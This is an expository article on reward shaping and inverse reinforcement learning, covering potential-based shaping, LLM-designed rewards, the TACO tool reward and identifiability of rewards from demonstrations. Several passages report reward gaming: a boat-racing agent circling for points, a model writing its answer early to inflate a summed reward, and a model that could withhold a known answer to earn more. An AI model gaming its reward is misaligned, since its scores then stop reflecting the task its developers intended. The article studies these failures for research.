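Language models have made it much easier to produce extra rewards. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote code for the shaping rewards in small grid tasks. In one task with a key and a door, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without shaping and 97.6% of the time after the model had revised its code using feedback from short training runs. But in a task with a gap in a wall of lava, the model's first attempt lowered the average success rate from 64.4% to 38.2%, with wide variation between runs. These rewards do not have the potential form, and the researchers state that the rewards carry no guarantee.

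In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) do invoke the theorem. They have a language model break a task into subgoals and score the agent's progress towards the current one. They use the score as a potential and conclude that shaping with it cannot change the optimal policies, however wrong the score is.

Their proof is for tasks that never end, but the example they use to check it ends once the agent has gone forward twice, which earns 1. Staying at the start loses 0.1 each time, and γ = 0.9. Without shaping, finishing is worth 0.9. With a potential of 1 everywhere, they report a shaped value of 0.71. If the final state had a potential of zero, the shaped value would be 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the extra 0.81 is the discounted potential of the final state. The best policy happened to stay the same in all four of their tests, but it would change with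 a potential of −3 in every state, which their proposition also allows. Finishing would then be worth 1.47, and staying at the start for ever would be worth 2.

Their algorithm has another problem when the subgoal changes. Suppose an agent picks up a key and scores 1 for "get the key". On the next step the subgoal is "open the door", for which the same state scores 0.2. The agent gains a potential of 1 but gives up only 0.2, so the shaping terms no longer cancel. The algorithm could avoid this by scoring the new state against the new subgoal. Neither problem affected their trial with a learning agent, because they had turned shaping off to save computing time.

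*TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes a more limited claim. The researchers train models that answer questions about images and can write code to zoom in on a detail. To find out whether zooming helped, they make the model give a short answer before and after the tool call. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0. The extra reward is the second score minus the first, which is a difference in potential with γ = 1.

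Rewarding the difference between the two scores prevented one kind of gaming. When Feng and colleagues rewarded the sum instead, the model could raise both scores by writing its answer early in its reasoning. Its reward for correct final answers rose quickly at first but ended lower than with ordinary training. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 67.5% with the sum and 72.0% with the difference.

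The method still departs from the theorem in several ways. Full potential shaping would also give the model the first score on reaching the point before the tool call, and subtract the second score at the end. Without these terms, a model that is wrong before the call and right after it gains 2, while a model that was right all along gains nothing. A model could in principle earn more by withholding an answer it already has, although Feng and colleagues keep the weight of this reward low. They also switch the reward off when the tool call made the answer worse, and instead penalise the call through the reward for the final answer.

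The training algorithm compares eight attempts at the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each and divides by the spread. Correct potential shaping adds the same total to every attempt that starts from the same state. If the algorithm scores whole attempts, subtracting the average removes this total and the shaping has no effect. Any effect must then come from parts of the shaping that break the theorem's conditions, or from assigning credit to individual steps. Dividing by the spread also discards the size of the potential, so a single useful call among eight attempts gets the same credit whether it gained 1 or 2.

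Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they use normalisation and that the short answers are approximate, and they call their use of the theorem "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee". The inaccuracy of the short answers matters less than the normalisation, because the theorem allows any potential, even a poor one.

### When the original reward is wrong

All these methods are meant to protect the original reward from errors in the added one, but they do not correct errors in the original reward. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described an agent they had trained on a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course but not for finishing the race. The agent found a place where it could circle and hit the same targets each time they reappeared, and it never finished the race.

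The boat circled because of the game's own score, whereas the bicycle circled because of an added reward. Suppose circling is worth 120 points and finishing is worth 100. A potential that rises towards the finishing line changes both totals by the same amount, so circling remains better by 20. To make the boat finish, the designer has to change which policy is best, which potential shaping cannot do.

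The same limit applies to language models. Feng and colleagues use the same automatic checker for the final answer and for the short answers that define the potential. If the checker accepts a wrong answer, the potential inherits the mistake, and even perfect shaping would preserve the incentive to give that answer. In other systems, a reward model learned from human judgements replaces the task's reward. Bahrpeyma notes that policy invariance is then undefined unless an explicit construction relates the new reward to the original task.

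## Inferring rewards from behaviour, 2000 to 2026

A designer who cannot write down a correct reward can try to infer one by watching a demonstrator who already does the task well, such as a human driver. In this approach, called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the designer looks for a reward function that explains the demonstrator's choices. Usually many reward functions explain them equally well, partly because of potential shaping.

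### What an optimal policy reveals

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell described every reward under which an observed policy is optimal. They assumed that the observer knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor, and that the reward depends only on the state. If R lists the rewards of all the states, then the policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

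(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here P_π is the matrix of transition probabilities under π, P_a is the matrix for an agent that always takes action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is V^π, the value of each state under π. Multiplying it by P_π or P_a gives the expected value of the next state. So the inequality means that the expected value of the next state is at least as high under the demonstrator's action as under any other. The immediate reward cancels because it is the same for every action.

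Suppose a person can stay put or move between two places, A and B, and always goes to B and stays there. The value of B then exceeds the value of A by R(B) − R(A), so the inequality only requires R(B) to be at least R(A). Rewards of 0 at A and 1 at B fit the behaviour, and so do −3 and 100. The all-zero reward also fits, and it satisfies the inequality in every task, because a person with no preferences might do anything.

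Ng and Russell suggested choosing the candidate reward under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin. They limited the size of the rewards, since otherwise doubling them would always double the margin. They also added a penalty that favours rewards of zero in most states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. With a limit of 1 and no penalty, the rule gives A a reward of −1 and B a reward of 1. It gives this answer whether the person slightly prefers B or cares about nothing else, so the margin is a convention that provides no evidence about the person. A strong enough penalty makes the rule choose the all-zero reward again.

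The 1999 theorem adds a family of candidates, since any potential shaping of R explains the behaviour equally well. Watching the same person in more environments would not distinguish these candidates, as long as the discount factor stayed the same. In a single known environment, many other changes to R also leave the behaviour the same, such as raising B's reward from 1 to 100.

### Varying the task

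Assuming the reward depends only on the state removes most of the ambiguity that shaping creates. The term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) involves two states unless Φ is constant, and a constant Φ just adds the same number to every reward. New tasks can then separate the remaining candidate rewards.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished differences between rewards that are only a matter of units from differences that an experiment could reveal. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A person who can walk freely between three places will always go to the third, whether the rewards are 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 100, but an observer can tell these rewards apart by offering the person a choice between the second place for certain and a gamble between the other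 two.

Amin, Jiang and Singh used a simpler experiment in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), in which the observer adds a known task reward to the person's own. In each state the person can stay forever or leave for a reference state where the total reward is zero. Suppose the person's own reward for a state is 0.3, and the observer knows only that it lies between −1 and 1. With a task reward of 0 the person stays, so the unknown reward is at least 0. With −0.5 the person leaves, so it is at most 0.5. With −0.25 the person stays, which narrows it to between 0.25 and 0.5.

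The observer can search all the states at once, so each demonstration halves the interval containing each state's reward. After ten demonstrations, each interval is about 0.002 wide. This recovers the reward up to a constant, and the task reward fixes its scale.

The method requires the observer to be free to invent tasks, which is hard to arrange outside a laboratory. Amin and colleagues also considered tasks that arrive in an arbitrary order, where they could not guarantee identification. Instead, they showed that the agent loses more than ε compared with the person's best policy at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) times, where d is the number of unknown rewards. If the same task repeats, the agent learns nothing more about the reward, but it can copy the first demonstration.

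### Demonstrators who sometimes choose differently

An optimal policy shows which action is best but not by how much. A demonstrator who sometimes takes other actions can reveal more, if better actions are more likely. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied an agent that maximises its reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. If the bonus has weight λ, the agent takes action a in state s with probability

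π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ),

where Q and V include future bonuses. If the agent takes one of two actions 80% of the time, their Q-values differ by λ ln 4, or about 1.39λ. The observer still can't tell whether the preferred action earns more now or leads to a better state.

Cao and colleagues wrote down every reward that produces the observed policy. For each function v over states there is exactly one such reward that has v as its value function:

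f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

Replacing one v with another changes the reward by potential shaping, averaged over the next states. The observer is therefore missing one number per state. Cao and colleagues note that the economists Magnac and Thesmar had reached a similar result in 2002, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to very general sets of states and actions. Researchers often add a constraint that, like the margin rule, selects one reward from the set without any new evidence, as in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025).

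New evidence can come from a second agent that has the same reward but a different discount factor. Suppose that the first agent uses γ₁ and the observer's candidate differs from the true reward by γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s). For an agent that uses γ₂, this difference equals

[γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′).

The part in brackets is harmless shaping for the second agent, but the rest acts as a real reward for arriving in s′. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 and a potential of 10 at B, the second agent should behave under the candidate reward as if every arrival at B earned an extra 4. If it doesn't, the observer can reject the candidate.

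A second environment can work in the same way. The average E[Φ(s′)] depends on the transition probabilities, so a reward defined on states and actions that fits in one environment usually fails in another. The method requires the true reward to be the same function of state and action in both environments. If the reward may also depend on the next state, a shaped reward fits both, as the 1999 theorem implies.

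Cao and colleagues proved that two agents are enough to recover the reward up to a constant if their tasks are "value-distinguishing". This means that two value functions can account for the same reward in both tasks only if at least one of them is constant. The condition fails if actions have too little influence on what happens next. Even when it holds, small errors in the estimated policies produce large errors in the reward if the two tasks are nearly identical. The observer must also know both discount factors and be sure that the two agents share a reward, which is hard to establish for people.

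### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what an observer with unlimited data could not determine about the reward. They allowed the reward to depend on the next state, which introduces another ambiguity, S′-redistribution. This changes the rewards for different next states but keeps the average reward for each state-action pair the same.

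| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| Optimal policies | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |
| Boltzmann-rational policies | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state; any change to transitions the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Any change to impossible transitions |

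A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ\*(s, a)), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. Its behaviour leaves the same ambiguity about the reward as that of the entropy-seeking agent of Cao and colleagues. In comparisons, a person judges which of two pieces of behaviour has the higher return, and makes more mistakes when the returns are close. Comparing fragments reveals the most about the reward because the person can compare a single transition with an empty fragment, whose return is zero, which gives the transition's reward directly.

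The judge's mistakes are useful here because their frequency shows how far apart two returns are. An error-free judge reveals only the order. Suppose one action earns 5 for certain and another earns 0 or 8 with equal probability. The certain 5 is better than the gamble's average of 4. If the 8 were a 12, the judge would still rank the three outcomes in the same order, but the gamble would be better, with an average of 6. Inferring the size of the difference from mistakes requires knowing exactly how their frequency depends on the returns, which nobody knows for real people.

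Skalse and colleagues argue that ambiguity is harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same answer to the observer's question. An observer who wants an optimal policy for the same environment does not need to know the size of B's reward. Optimal behaviour generally does not provide enough information to rank all policies, but Boltzmann-rational behaviour does. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) applies the same idea to interacting agents and aims to find a reward that preserves their strategic behaviour, which need not be the exact reward.

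Developers of language models commonly train a reward model by asking people which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer. Under the usual noise model, the predicted preference depends only on the difference between the scores that the reward model gives the two answers. The predicted chance that people choose the first answer is 88% whether the scores are 3 and 1 or 103 and 101. The comparisons therefore cannot determine any term b(x) in the reward that depends only on the prompt x.

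This follows from the cancellation in the 1999 theorem. If the prompt x is the starting state and the answer is the trajectory, shaping shifts the score of every answer to x by −Φ(x). The table requires equal potentials in all starting states only because it allows comparisons between trajectories with different starts. If the two answers being compared always share a prompt, the potential can differ between prompts.

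The extra term doesn't affect which answer to a prompt is best, but it makes scores for different prompts incomparable. A developer could therefore go wrong by using the scores to find the prompts a model handles worst, or by sending every answer that scores below 2 to a human reviewer.

### Using an inferred reward somewhere else

An observer often wants to use the inferred reward in a new environment, for example to train a robot in simulation and then run it in a building. Suppose an action leads to one of two next states with equal probability. The rewards for the two outcomes could be 1 and 1, or 10 and −8. Both pairs average 1, so a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator behaves identically under either. If the probabilities in the new environment are 10% and 90%, the first pair still averages 1, but the second averages −6.2.

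| Rewards for the two outcomes | Average at 50/50 | Average at 10/90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 and −8 | 1 | −6.2 |

If the alternative is a safe action worth 0, the risky action is better under the first pair and much worse under the second.

Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. For any choice of expected rewards for the states and actions whose transition probabilities have changed, some reward function has those expected rewards in the new environment and differs from the true one only by S′-redistribution in the old environment. For instance, if the risky action's two rewards were −122.75 and 124.75, they would still average 1 at 50/50 but would average 100 at 10/90.

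The theorem holds for any change in the probabilities, but a smaller change needs larger rewards to shift the average by the same amount. If the probabilities moved from 50/50 to 49/51, the rewards would have to be −4,949 and 4,951 for the average to reach 100. If the observer knew that all rewards lay between −10 and 10, the average at 49/51 could only range from 0.82 to 1.18. Limits on the size of rewards can therefore make transfer between similar environments much safer than the theorem alone implies.

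Restricting the reward to depend only on state and action rules out S′-redistribution, but the averaged shaping term can still cause errors under new dynamics. Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem. The remainder (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) helps an observer who has data from both discount factors, but misleads one who has data from only one of them. Data from more environments can help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that sufficiently varied environments guarantee transfer even when they do not identify the reward completely.

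### Distances between rewards

To judge an inferred reward, researchers need to measure how far it is from the true one. Subtracting one from the other is misleading. Multiplying a reward by 100 makes it very different from the original by this measure but leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged. Two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together, even though they rank policies in opposite orders.

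EPIC, a distance that Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, ignores potential shaping and positive scaling. The STARC distances, which Skalse and Abate set out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also ignore S′-redistribution. One way to compute them starts by choosing a fixed policy π and replacing each reward with

E[R(s, a, s′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(s′)].

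Averaging over the next states removes S′-redistribution. Shaping lowers V^π by Φ, and this change cancels the terms that shaping adds to the reward. The method then divides the result by its overall size to remove scale before measuring the distance.

Two rewards have a STARC distance of zero exactly when they rank all policies identically. A small distance guarantees that optimising one reward loses little under the other, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. But these guarantees hold only for one environment and discount factor. Skalse and Abate proved that for any change in the transition probabilities, some two rewards that both fit the old data are at the maximum distance from each other in the new environment.

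### Wrong models of the demonstrator

So far the observer has known how the demonstrator turns rewards into actions, but for people this relation is unknown. Someone who always chooses tea over coffee may like tea more and always choose the better drink, or may like coffee more and always choose the worse one. These two decision rules are about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) studied learning the reward and the decision process together from behaviour alone, and showed that preferring the simplest combined explanation does not solve the problem, because this approach always admits degenerate solutions.

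The observer therefore has to assume a model of how the demonstrator chooses actions, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* identifies which errors in that model are harmless. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality still finds the right optimal policies if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. The observer can be wrong only about β and still rank all policies correctly, because an error in β only changes the scale of the inferred reward. If the observer assumes that the demonstrator is perfectly optimal, no error in that assumption is harmless.

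With any of these models, even a slight error in the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities can lead to the wrong optimal policies. This is a worst-case result, so it shows that the failure occurs for some reward, but not that it occurs for typical ones. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models sometimes caused large errors, but better models reduced them.

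Discounting is a likely place for such an error. Behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight such as 1/(1 + t) instead of γ^t. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits afterwards 30, and going home 0.

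Before buying, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it is better than going home. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. A person who doesn't foresee this change buys the membership and never exercises. One who foresees it doesn't buy, and one who sticks to the original plan buys and exercises. An observer who assumes exponential discounting would have to conclude that the first person found the purchase worthwhile in itself.

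Skalse and Abate proved that an observer who knows exactly how a person discounts may still be unable to work out what a consistent planner with the same preferences would do. In nearly all tasks of limited length, unless the first step of the person's discounting matches γ, some other reward explains the behaviour equally well but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting with factor γ.

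### Choosing for the worst case

An observer who can't identify the reward can still limit the resulting loss. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that the test of Skalse and colleagues gives only a yes or no answer, so it treats a difference that would cause almost no loss the same as a disastrous one. Their method, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, chooses the option with the smallest worst-case loss across all rewards that fit the data.

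Suppose the true rewards in the 10/90 example are either 1 and 1 or 10 and −8. The risky action could lose up to 6.2 compared with the best choice, and the safe action at most 1, so the method selects the safe action. If the agent can randomise, taking the risky action about 14% of the time lowers the worst expected loss to 0.86. Lazzati and Metelli use this remaining loss to measure how uninformative the data are for the intended use. If it is too large, the observer should collect more data before acting.

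Most existing methods instead pick an arbitrary reward that fits the data and optimise it as if it were the true one. When the goal is to output a reward, the worst-case choice may not fit the data, because the reward closest to all the candidates need not be one of them. The worst-case choice can also be hard to compute, and Lazzati and Metelli provide an efficient algorithm only for estimating how much better one policy is than another.

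The worst-case guarantee fails if the true reward is not among the candidates, which can happen when the model of the demonstrator is wrong. An observer can allow for this by assuming only that the demonstrator's return is within some margin t of the best possible. A larger t makes the candidates more likely to include the true reward, but it also admits more of them and can increase the worst-case loss.
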